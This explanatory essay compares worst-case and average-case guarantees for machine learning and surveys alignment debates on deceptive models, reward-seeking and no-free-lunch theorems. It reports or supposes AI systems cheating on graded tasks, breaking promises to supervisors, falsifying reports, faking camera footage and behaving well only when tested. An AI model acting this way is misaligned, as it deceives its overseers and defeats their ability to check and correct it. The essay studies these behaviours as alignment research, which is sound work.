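# Worst-case versus average-case guarantees for learned systems

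## What a guarantee about a learned system covers

A learned system, usually called a model, is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Spam filters, image classifiers and large language models are examples. A guarantee about a model is a promise about how often, or how badly, it will fail. A worst-case guarantee holds for every member of a stated set, including the least favourable one. An average-case guarantee concerns the expected result when cases occur with stated probabilities. A high-probability guarantee holds for all but a small stated fraction of random draws.

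Roughgarden (2020) points out in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* that a good worst-case guarantee frees users from having to work out which inputs matter to them. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, want methods that stay safe whichever model training happens to produce. Critics reply that learning works only because of assumptions about data, so a guarantee free of assumptions may be impossible or empty. This dispute is hard to judge because "worst case" can refer to the worst input, the worst data, the worst model or the worst luck in training. The same system can perform very differently in each of these cases.

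### How training produces a model

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces its subject with an example about papayas. A newcomer to a Pacific island wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. She tastes some and records the colour, softness and taste of each. These records are the training data. A papaya's colour and softness make up an input, and "tasty" or "not tasty" is its label. A learning algorithm takes the training data and returns a model, which is a rule that gives a label to any papaya, including those nobody has tasted.

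How often she meets a soft green papaya or a hard brown one depends on the input distribution, the probabilities of different inputs. The textbook treats the training examples as independent samples from this distribution, so every draw uses the same probabilities and no draw affects another. The algorithm has access only to the samples, not the distribution.

A loss is a number that measures how bad an output is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A model's true error is its average loss over the input distribution, which for this simple loss is the probability that it mislabels a newly drawn input. Its training error is its average loss over the training data, and the two can differ greatly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that repeats the recorded label for every papaya in the training data and answers "not tasty" for all others. Its training error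 is zero, but half of all papayas in their example are tasty, so its true error is one half.

One defence against this kind of memorising is to let the algorithm choose only from a restricted set of rules, called the hypothesis class, which is fixed before the algorithm sees any data. For papayas, the class might contain every rule of the form "tasty if the colour lies between these two values and the softness between those two". For a neural network, it contains every function the network can compute under some setting of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it.

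Neural network training also involves chance. It usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Changing the seed gives a different model, even with the same code and data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation across fifty training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, with only two outlier runs, both at the largest size, 410 million parameters. Individual answers varied considerably more. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement with the seed-0 model's multiple-choice answers was only about 0.5. Models this small get many questions wrong, which leaves more room for their answers to differ, so the figure may not hold for larger models. Still, the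 result shows that two models can have similar average accuracy but fail on different questions.

### Three models and a thousand inputs

Suppose a training procedure can return any of three models, and that users send 1,000 different inputs, all equally likely.

| Model | Chance that training returns it | Inputs on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | none |
| B | 0.09 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 500 others |

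The overall failure rate, averaged over training and over inputs, is 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00509, or about 0.5%. Nearly all of that comes from C, which only 1 training run in 100 produces. The worst model's failure rate is 50%. The chance of getting a model with any failing input at all is 10%. The single worst input, on which B fails, has a 9% probability of failure. All four figures are correct, but a developer could make the procedure look quite safe or quite alarming by quoting only one of them.

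### Four things that can vary

A guarantee can cover a finished model's loss across different inputs. The worst case is the model's highest loss on any input, which is 0 for A and 1 for both B and C. The average loss is the failure rate, which is 0% for A, 0.1% for B and 50% for C. A high-probability guarantee bounds the loss on all but a small fraction of inputs, and B meets one that excludes 0.1% of them.

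In practice the set of inputs is often much narrower than "everything a user could send". Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, start from one image and ask for a proof that the model gives the same label to every image that differs from it by at most ε in any pixel. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, relax this to most nearby inputs. They argue that training against the worst nearby input can be overly conservative and reduce performance on ordinary inputs.

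Safety tests often use averages over inputs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of attempts in which an AI agent cheated on its task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figure for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon is 8.0%. An agent would get this score if it cheated in 8% of attempts in every scenario, but also if it cheated in every attempt in two scenarios and never in the other 23.

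**The data distribution, or the task.** A failure rate depends on which inputs are common, and the mix of inputs in use is rarely exactly the mix the model was tested on. This difference is called distribution shift. If B's one bad input made up half of all traffic, B would fail half the time. A worst-case guarantee here bounds the failure rate under every distribution in a stated set, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) calls the ambiguity set.

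The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the size of that set. If no input may become more than twice as likely as before, B's failure rate can rise only to 0.2%, while C's can rise to 100%, because its 500 bad inputs could fill the whole distribution. If the set contains every possible distribution, one of them puts all its weight on the model's worst input, so the guarantee is the same as the worst case over inputs.

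An average or high-probability guarantee across distributions requires assigning probabilities to the distributions themselves. A company that installs one model in many hospitals could ask for a low mean failure rate across hospitals, or for a failure rate under 1% in 95 hospitals out of 100. A task includes the correct labels as well as the distribution, and the labels can also vary. For example, people on the next island may prefer firm papayas.

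**The model.** A guarantee can also cover a set of models on a fixed distribution. The set might be A, B and C, the whole hypothesis class, or any model an attacker could put in the developer's hands. The worst case is the failure rate of the worst model in the set, which is 50% for A, B and C. An average requires weights, and the right choice isn't obvious. Weighting A, B and C equally gives 16.7%. A high-probability guarantee bounds the failure rate for all but a small fraction of the models, where the fraction also depends on the chosen weights.

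**The training run.** A run is one execution of the training procedure, with its own seed and perhaps its own sample of data. Considering runs gives each model a probability, which a set of models alone doesn't have. The failure rate averaged over runs is 0.5% rather than 16.7%, because nine runs in ten return A. With probability 0.99, training returns a model that fails on at most 0.1% of inputs. The worst run returns C, which fails on 50% of inputs.

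So far the worst run has returned the worst model in the hypothesis class, but it need not. Suppose the class also contained a model D that failed on every input, and no run ever returned D. The worst model in the class would then fail 100% of the time, while the worst run would still return a model that fails 50% of the time. A guarantee over the whole class would have to account for D, even though training never produces it.

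*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) makes a related point about rare misaligned models that could slip through training. The training algorithm doesn't search for them, so "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all". Shlegeris contrasts this with a misaligned AI that searches for a plan its overseers will miss. That search selects for the bad case, so the rarity of such plans is little comfort. This seems right, but it doesn't settle how rare is rare enough. A 1% chance of model C might be tolerable in a spam filter but not in a system that controls a power station.

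Let L(m, x) be the loss of model m on input x, and R(m, p) its average loss when inputs come from distribution p. Let m(s) be the model that run s returns. Max is the largest value over the stated set, E is the average and Pr is the probability. The tolerated level is t, and δ is the fraction of cases allowed to exceed it.

| What varies | Worst case | Average | High probability |
|---|---|---|---|
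| Input x | maxₓ L(m, x) ≤ t | Eₓ L(m, x) ≤ t | Prₓ[L(m, x) ≤ t] ≥ 1 − δ |
| Distribution p | maxₚ R(m, p) ≤ t | Eₚ R(m, p) ≤ t | Prₚ[R(m, p) ≤ t] ≥ 1 − δ |
| Model m | maxₘ R(m, p) ≤ t | Eₘ R(m, p) ≤ t | Prₘ[R(m, p) ≤ t] ≥ 1 − δ |
| Training run s | maxₛ R(m(s), p) ≤ t | Eₛ R(m(s), p) ≤ t | Prₛ[R(m(s), p) ≤ t] ≥ 1 − δ |

### The order of "worst" and "average"

In many guarantees, two of these vary at once, and then the order of the operations matters. The 9% and the 10% in the example both combine a worst case over inputs with an average over runs.

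Imagine a saboteur who wants the system to fail and may choose one input. If she has to name it before training starts, her best choice is B's bad input, which works whenever training returns B: 9%. Any of C's bad inputs would work only 1% of the time. If she can wait until training has finished and inspect the model, she succeeds whenever it has any failing input, so she wins against B and against C: 10%. In symbols:

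maxₓ Eₛ L(m(s), x) = 0.09, while Eₛ maxₓ L(m(s), x) = 0.10.

The second quantity can never be smaller than the first, because a saboteur who has seen the model can still choose the input she would have chosen without seeing it. The gap here is only one percentage point, but it can be much larger. Suppose there were 1,000 equally likely models, each failing on exactly one input and no two on the same one. An input the saboteur chose in advance would cause a failure with probability 0.1%, while one she chose after seeing the model would cause a failure with certainty. A developer who checks a fixed list of inputs across many training seeds is estimating something like the first quantity, but the second is the relevant one if the concern is an attacker who can probe the finished model.

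Le and Cao's experiment suggests that real networks can look alike on average but very different in the worst case. They trained ten small classifiers of handwritten digits that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy averaged 99.468%, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.057 percentage points. They also ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no nearby image gets a different label, on 100 test images per model. When "nearby" meant within ε = 0.007, the verifier succeeded on 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation across seeds of 28.9 percentage points.

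The method exaggerates the contrast a little. Le and Cao stopped each run once test accuracy reached 99.4%, which keeps the accuracies close together. The verifier had five minutes per image, so an image without a proof may not have a failing neighbour. Ten seeds is also a small sample. Even so, the spread was above 20 points at all three values of ε they report for the digits. On a second task, spotting frost in photographs of Mars, it reached 11.8 points, compared with 0.198 for accuracy. Keeping the best seed is not a dependable fix. For the digits, seeds that did well on one half of the test images also did well on the other half, but this was much less reliable for Mars.

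### Acceptable and optimal

If a model's loss is at most t on every input in a set, its average loss is also at most t under any distribution over that set, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. A worst-case guarantee over the 1,000 inputs therefore covers every possible mix of them, but not a 1,001st input. A bound on the average does not imply the same bound on the worst case. With a tolerance of 1%, the example procedure passes on its overall average of 0.5% but fails badly on its worst model.

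The option with the best worst case is not always the right choice, because all the available options may be bad. Suppose A is unavailable and the choice is between B and a coin flip that is wrong half the time on every input. The coin's expected loss on its worst input is 0.5, and B's is 1. The coin therefore wins under the worst-case rule, although it is wrong 500 times as often as B. B and C tie under the same rule.

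Roughgarden gives an example from ordinary computing. A computer keeps k blocks of data, called pages, in a small fast memory. When a program requests a page that isn't there, the computer must fetch it and evict another. For every deterministic eviction policy, there is a sequence of requests on which it misses every time, while a policy that could see the future would miss at most one request in k. All deterministic policies therefore have the same worst-case miss rate, 100%, so each is optimal among them by that measure. Yet evicting the least recently used page works well in practice, because programs tend to request the same pages again soon.

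The remedy he describes still considers the worst case, but over a smaller set of inputs. It gives informative bounds on the miss rate for all sequences that request at most a fixed number of different pages within a window of a given length. Kuhn and colleagues give a similar account of their own field, where researchers turned to ambiguity sets of distributions out of concern that planning for the worst single outcome was too conservative. Smoothed analysis makes a similar compromise by adding slight random noise to an input that an adversary has chosen.

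## The demand that an alignment method work for every model training might produce

Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, has argued for one of the strictest standards in AI alignment. He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. In 2021 he wrote that most ideas for preventing this depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn and how they generalise. He wanted a method that would work whatever those facts turned out to be.

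### Proposals and failure stories

In his research, Christiano thinks of a training method that might avoid egregious misalignment, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it fails. If he finds one, he repairs or replaces the method and starts again. The story can be unlikely, but it has to stay consistent with what he knows about the world as he fills in the details. A method also fails if it is uncompetitive, meaning that the AI it produces is much weaker or more expensive than one trained without the safeguards, because otherwise a method could pass by producing a useless AI.

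One series of Christiano's examples begins with plain human feedback. An AI watches the world through cameras and chooses motor actions. Its developers train one model to predict what the cameras will record after a given series of actions, and another to predict how people would rate the resulting video. The AI then searches for plans whose predicted videos would get high ratings. In his failure story, the predictive model comes to capture more about the world than the raters understand. Under some plans, the AI gains influence in ways that people can't recognise, then uses it to tamper with the cameras. The faked footage can look better than footage of any real future, so the search picks one of these plans.

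An obvious fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they would have missed. In the next story, training produced the predictive model by searching through many candidate accounts of physics and keeping one that worked. That account also covers events off camera, such as what code a particular computer is running. The search was far too large for the assistants to repeat or divide among themselves, so they cannot access what the model has learned about those events. Developers who refuse to use the predictive model fall behind their competitors, but if they use it, the AI may again find a plan that fakes the footage.

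In imitative generalization, training searches for an account of the world that people can understand, find plausible, and use to predict the video themselves, rather than for any model that predicts it. People who understood such an account could, with luck, also work out whether someone had hacked the camera. In Christiano's story of how this could fail, the AI learns an account written entirely in terms of atoms, with an easy recipe for reading the video data off the simulated atoms. Nothing in the account connects atoms to people or cameras. Adding that connection would make the account more complicated, and so less probable by the standards of the search, without improving its predictions, so the search leaves it out.

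This story turned out to be contradictory, because a computer can't run a detailed atomic simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But Christiano thought a less extreme version was still possible. In that version, the AI would have to reason about some things in rough, high-level terms, but those terms might still be foreign to people. He concluded that the failure could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the method.

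A reader of his post compared the procedure with counterexample-guided synthesis, a technique for writing programs automatically. Let Safe(a, w) mean that method a avoids egregious misalignment in world w, where a world includes the facts about which models training produces. Christiano wants to establish that:

there is a method a such that, for every plausible world w, Safe(a, w).

Checking a method against every possible world is hard, so the technique keeps a short list of worlds, finds a method that is safe in all of them, then looks for another world where that method fails and adds it to the list. With programs, a solver can sometimes prove that no counterexample remains. In alignment, the search ends when people can't think of another way the method could fail, which is weaker evidence. Christiano accepts this because he doesn't expect a proof of safety, only convincing arguments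 and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw.

He put the chance of finding a method with no known plausible failure story at 25–50%, and called the grounds for this "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One is that theoretical problems surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear reason why none exists, so even a failed search might identify a simple case in which misalignment looks unavoidable. He also gave about even odds that theory would produce no big insights and only experiments would matter.

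The stricter target could still be easier to work on. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. A method that has to work everywhere also has to work in simple, extreme cases, so researchers can focus on those. And a successful method would have a good chance of working even if nobody had predicted what future AI would look like. Another reader doubted the first two advantages, since considering every plausible failure seems to require understanding the method's behaviour anyway, and solutions to toy problems often fail on real ones. Christiano replied that researchers were still far from a method that passed even the toy cases, so they could iterate quickly for a while. That seems a fair defence of starting with toy cases, though he called it an open question how close a method that passed them would be to working.

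### Which reasons justify covering every model

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst case, and these reasons support quite different guarantees.

One reason to demand a worst-case guarantee is that an opponent is optimising against you, as when a misaligned AI searches for a harmful plan that its overseers will miss. This justifies a guarantee over every action such an AI might take, but it justifies one over every model training might produce only if the opponent can also choose the model, as an attacker who tampers with training might.

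Training may also be selecting from mostly bad models. Shlegeris cites a claim about the odds from Hubinger and colleagues, who wrote that "there are more paths to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment". He notes that if half the models training might find were aligned, there would be a 50% chance of surviving. A developer who believes that most of them are misaligned should expect a bad model, but that is an average-case judgement, and better evidence about the odds could overturn it.

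Another kind of reason for assuming the worst case is that a solution to it also works in every easier case. Cryptographers, for example, assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody is listening. Shlegeris's example from alignment is relaxed adversarial training, one approach to making models robust. Researchers developing it assume that they have no tools for interpreting a model's internals. They expect to have such tools, but they want a method that doesn't rely on them. Of Shlegeris's reasons, this is the one that supports covering every plausible model, and it is close to Christiano's. But it is a reason for choosing a research problem, and isn't evidence that a bad model will appear.

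The argument from marginal impact is that researchers should work on the scenarios where extra work helps most. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success, p, is a logistic function of progress minus difficulty, so p rises with progress at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0099 when p is 1% or 99%, so a little extra work raises p about 25 times as much in the first case. An optimist should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than expected, and a pessimist on scenarios that are better than expected. Neither should concentrate on the very worst scenarios, where extra work changes little, so this is a poor argument for covering every model. A commenter added that scenarios with even odds may not be the best choice if everyone else is already working on them.

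Shlegeris also points out that unlikely failures can add up. He doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will infiltrate the team that labels the training data, but he suspects there are about a hundred scenarios of similar plausibility. If each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 63%. This supports taking many precautions against particular failures, rather than finding one method that handles every model.

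How to answer someone who calls a scenario far-fetched depends on the reason for considering the worst case. If the reason is an opponent, the answer is that the opponent will look for far-fetched options. If the reason is a claim that most models are bad, the two sides need to argue about the actual odds. A researcher who wants a general method can agree that the scenario is unlikely and keep working on it, at least until someone shows that the pessimistic assumption makes the problem impossible.

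### How far the comparison with cryptography goes

Christiano also appeals to cryptography, where, he says, people at first told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually replaced them with exact definitions. But those definitions are worst-case only in some respects. A typical security proof covers every attacker within some limit on computing power but averages over the random key.

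In one simple cipher, two people share a key of 128 random bits, which they use only once. To send a 128-bit message, the sender flips each bit where the key has a 1. An eavesdropper without the key sees what look like random bits, and every possible message remains as likely as it was before. But if the key happens to be all zeros, the message goes out unchanged. The cipher is still secure in the cryptographer's sense, because the chance of drawing that key is only 2⁻¹²⁸ and the eavesdropper can't tell when it has happened.

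The order of "worst" and "average" matters here just as it did for the saboteur who chose an input before or after training. For every key there is some attacker who succeeds, namely one whose program happens to contain that key. Let W(A, k) be 1 if attacker A guesses key k in a single try, and 0 otherwise. Then

max_A E_k W(A, k) = 2⁻¹²⁸, while E_k max_A W(A, k) = 1.

Cryptographers try to make the quantity on the left small. No cipher could do the same for the one on the right.

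In alignment, the closest counterpart to a cryptographic key is the training seed. By analogy, a developer could ask for a method that withstands every attacker but may fail for a tiny fraction of seeds. Demanding safety for every model that training could return is more like demanding security for every key, including all zeros. Christiano's standard is probably less strict, since a story that required an astronomically unlucky seed would hardly count as plausible. His plausibility requirement partly serves the purpose of probability in a security proof, but it sets no numerical threshold.

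Cryptographers know what a random key does to a message, so they can calculate the average over keys. Developers can draw a training seed just as randomly, but the analogy is incomplete because nobody knows how often a random seed leads to a deceptive model. If the data or the scoring causes the deception, every seed may produce a deceptive model, and then averaging over seeds offers no protection.

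One reader asked why the cryptography analogy didn't make Christiano more pessimistic. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe the attacks that a system's security proof leaves out, and that such gaps persist mostly because people don't prioritize security. He also found the analogy less convincing than the reader did, because alignment seemed to him more about not creating an adversary than about withstanding one, and he wasn't sure the same difficulties would arise.

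### What makes a failure story plausible

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised Christiano's post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, said he would have a hard time applying the method because one story of failure seemed to rule out every proposal. In that story, developers can't fully control what a model learns. However many circumstances they consider, there will be others, and in one of those a rule that had worked everywhere else could make the model do something unsafe. Only a proof that assumed nothing about the circumstances could exclude this, and Shah thought such a proof was close to impossible.

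Christiano answered that this was roughly where he would start. He would then ask which rule the model had learned, in which circumstance it failed, and why the failure led the model to kill people. He would then look for a flaw in the story, for instance by showing that some other model did better on the training data or was easier to find in training. He agreed that he could add only so much detail before he had to use his judgement. Shah didn't think they disagreed, but said he couldn't yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions.

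Christiano's way of breaking a story relies on beliefs about which models training finds, so his standard uses assumptions about training to decide which models count. This is not a fatal problem, because every worst-case guarantee has to cover some set of cases, and without any restriction the demand may be impossible to meet, which is how critics read the no-free-lunch theorems. The main weakness is that nobody has written down which models are in this set. Two careful researchers could therefore disagree about whether a method passes and have no agreed way to settle it.

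Another reader tried to place the standard on a scale of strictness. At the lenient end, a developer accepts a method given a story about how it works. A stricter developer searches hard for failures and accepts the method if failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome. Under Christiano's standard, the developer accepts it only if the search finds no plausible failure. A still stricter standard requires that the developer can't think of any logically and physically possible failure. Christiano saw no firm line between the last two, and was content for the most plausible remaining failure to become less and less plausible over time.

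### Gradient descent is not an opponent

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce the loss. It doesn't search for models that will betray their developers. Shlegeris therefore thinks what matters is how common bad models are. He admits he had been getting this wrong until a few days earlier.

His point is a good objection to covering the whole hypothesis class. It has less force against covering models that training occasionally produces, because developers test models, discard the ones that fail, and train again. Suppose 50% of runs give a sound model, 49% give one that visibly misbehaves, and 1% give a deceptive one that misbehaves only when nobody is testing it. After developers discard the visible failures, about 2% of the remaining models are deceptive. If instead 1% of runs give a sound model, 1% give a deceptive one,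 and 98% give one that visibly misbehaves, half of the models that remain after the same tests are deceptive.

The deceptive model is equally rare in both cases, and gradient descent isn't aimed at producing it in either. The cases differ in how many sound models also pass the tests. The useful figure is therefore the share of deceptive models among those that pass, which can be much higher than their share of all runs.

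### Counting possible models

The claim that there are more paths to deceptive alignment might lead someone to estimate that frequency by counting. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2024 that this kind of reasoning would equally show that neural networks can't generalise, which is false. Suppose there are 20 kinds of papaya and the newcomer has tasted 10 of them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label the other 10, and only one is right for all of them. If training picked among these labellings with equal probability, it would do no better than a coin flip on the untasted kinds. Real networks often do far better, so training can't be giving every function an equal chance.

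Evan Hubinger, who had helped make the original claim, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the settings of a network's weights rather than the functions those settings compute. Many different settings compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have more settings because they leave more of the network free to vary. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks will generalise, but not that they will generalise as their developers intended.

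In a toy example, a model is a string of 20 bits, and a rule that takes n bits to write leaves the other 20 − n free. An honest rule of 3 bits then corresponds to 2¹⁷ = 131,072 strings. Suppose that eight deceptive rules, each with a different hidden aim, fit the training data equally well. If each takes 4 bits, together they correspond to 8 × 2¹⁶ = 524,288 strings, four times as many as the honest rule. If each takes 7 bits, the total is 8 × 2¹³ = 65,536, half as many. Whether deceptive strings outnumber honest ones therefore depends on the lengths of the rules, and nobody knows how to measure those lengths for the aims of a real network.

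Joe Carlsmith, whose 2023 report on scheming AI was one of Belrose and Pope's targets, had put more weight on a looser argument. Many different aims would give a model a reason to behave well during training, so without evidence about which of them training produces, it would be rash to call scheming very unlikely. The comparison with papayas is a weaker objection to this version, mostly because this version claims less. The argument supports taking the possibility of scheming seriously but barely narrows down its probability.

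A similar disagreement followed Christiano's post. One reader observed that most possible bridge designs fall down, yet anyone could reliably win money by betting that newly finished bridges will stand. Another replied that this relies on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stands, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent in alignment. Christiano preferred a comparison with insecure software. Software may be insecure by default, but he thinks of the insecurity as the result of avoidable mistakes.

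Even a correct count of weight settings could mislead, because gradient descent moves from one setting to the next rather than drawing them at random. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) presents a theory of how this happens in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, receives a score called the reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The theory predicts that training passes from simple rules of behaviour that score badly to complex ones that score well. In a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares, performance improved in sudden steps while a measure of the model's complexity rose. This is a small test, but it suggests that the order in which training reaches candidate models matters as well as their number.

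### What reinforcement learning selects for

Experiments can sometimes measure directly what we could only guess at by counting. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, a dependence the paper calls reward-seeking. The grader is the automated process that scores the model in training. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

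The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on thousands of invented documents about coding style. For example, in one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed this. If each copy then tended to write code in the style the grader preferred in its documents, the model was following the grader's preference over users'.

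To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They attribute this mainly to that model's training being too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader.

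They then examined four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a capabilities-focused OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law. The model's choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

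Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
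| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the larger change was the fall to 9%. The late model mostly kept its promise, but only when it believed that the grader cared. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports gave a similar pattern. These results come from a single training run, so they don't show how often other runs would produce the same trait.

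How could training spread a trait that nobody set out to reward? *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, suppose that training multiplies the probability of each behaviour by a weight w, which is larger for behaviours that earn more reward. Let z be 1 for a behaviour that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't. The trait's overall frequency then changes by

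Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average weight and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when behaviours with the trait tend to have larger weights. If half of all behaviour shows the trait and its average weight is 1.2, against 0.8 for the rest, one update raises the trait's frequency from 50% to 60%. It makes no difference whether the trait caused the higher reward or merely accompanied it.

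In the paper's toy experiment, reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. A trait that played no part in the reward became more common when it correlated positively with that quality and less common when it correlated negatively. The trait couldn't spread if no action showed it. More generally, a trait's starting frequency affects how common it becomes. With the same weights of 1.2 and 0.8, a trait that begins at 1% reaches only about 1.5% after one update. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates a related effect, in which, when the options earn equal reward, training can amplify whatever the model already tends to do.

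In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including Shlegeris, present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. They tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader wants can help with nearly every kind of test, while a trick for passing one kind helps only with that kind.

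*Physics of RL* proposes the same hypothesis based on a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. When starting probability and task diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. Each tenfold cut in the starting probability can therefore be offset by multiplying task diversity by about the same factor.

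If this holds for other training runs, reward-seeking would be common enough to weigh heavily in any average over runs, and catching it would not require worst-case reasoning. That counters the suggestion that bad models may be too uncommon to worry about, but it also weakens the case for covering every conceivable model, since researchers could concentrate on the traits that training favours. Reward-seeking is not the same as egregious misalignment, though. A model may pursue approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim until oversight ends, and the measurements by Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish the two.

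Evidence on how far such traits spread is mixed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated freely on graded tasks but did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests that involved no hacking or grading. When the prompt announced a grade and the grader was clearly visible, it did things it otherwise refused to do. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is more pessimistic, noting that real training environments have led to egregious misalignment when models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. It regards the cases so far as the easy version of the problem.

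Christiano's recent statements also concern what training commonly produces. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Wiblin describes the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work as a backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. This role is more modest than setting a standard every method must meet, and the argument from generality supports it well.

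Selection can also favour traits that developers want. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations. These examples made up only a small share of the training data, yet the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. It also held up better against prompts designed to make it misbehave. This is encouraging evidence about typical behaviour, but a benchmark is a kind of grader, so a model that had only become better at getting high scores from graders might also improve on many of them.

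## What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

No-free-lunch theorems show that no learning algorithm does well at every task. Critics cite them against alignment methods meant to work in the worst case. The name covers two different results. David Wolpert's theorem, from the 1990s, is about an algorithm's average performance over all possible tasks, while the one in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook is about each algorithm's worst task.

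### Wolpert's average over all tasks

A target function is the rule that gives every input its correct label. Wolpert proved that if every possible target function counts equally, all learners have the same average error on inputs not in their training data. With two possible labels, that error is one half.

Suppose there are only four kinds of papaya. The newcomer has found that soft brown ones are tasty and hard green ones are not, and she has yet to try soft green or hard brown. Her learner predicts that soft green papayas are tasty and hard brown ones are not. Four target functions agree with what she has tasted:

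| Soft green | Hard brown | Learner's error on the two untasted kinds |
|---|---|---|
| tasty | tasty | 1/2 |
| tasty | not tasty | 0 |
| not tasty | tasty | 1 |
| not tasty | not tasty | 1/2 |

The average error is 1/2. Changing the two guesses would only reorder the last column, because one completion always matches both guesses, one matches neither, and two match exactly one. The same is true for the other three ways of labelling the kinds she tasted, so every learner has an average error of 1/2 over all 16 target functions.

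For the general proof, we choose any unseen input and pair each target function with the one that differs from it only there. The training data are the same for both functions, so the learner gives the same answer at that input, which is wrong for exactly one of them.

This applies even to algorithms that would hardly count as learners. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, using only the previous days' results. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction algorithms. Every algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. This includes the algorithm that predicts the past will continue, the one that predicts it will reverse, and the one that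 always predicts "tasty".

The theorem also covers labels that are partly random, as when a kind of papaya is tasty 70% of the time. But the proof requires the loss to be the same for a wrong "tasty" as for a wrong "not tasty", and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the result can fail for other losses.

### A bad task for every learner

The textbook theorem covers any learner trained on fewer than half of the possible inputs. Real learners easily meet this condition, since even for black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 10³⁰. For each such learner, there is a task that some rule labels perfectly, but on which the learner has a true error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 over the random draw of training data.

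The proof uses the same pairing argument. Suppose the learner gets m examples. Choose 2m inputs, make them equally likely, and ignore all others. At least half of the 2m inputs are then missing from the training data. Averaged over every way of labelling the 2m inputs, the learner is wrong on half of the missing ones, so its average error is at least 1/4. At least one labelling must be as bad as the average. For that labelling, let q be the probability that the error is 1/8 or more. The error can't exceed 1, so

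1/4 ≤ q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1/8,

which gives q ≥ 1/7.

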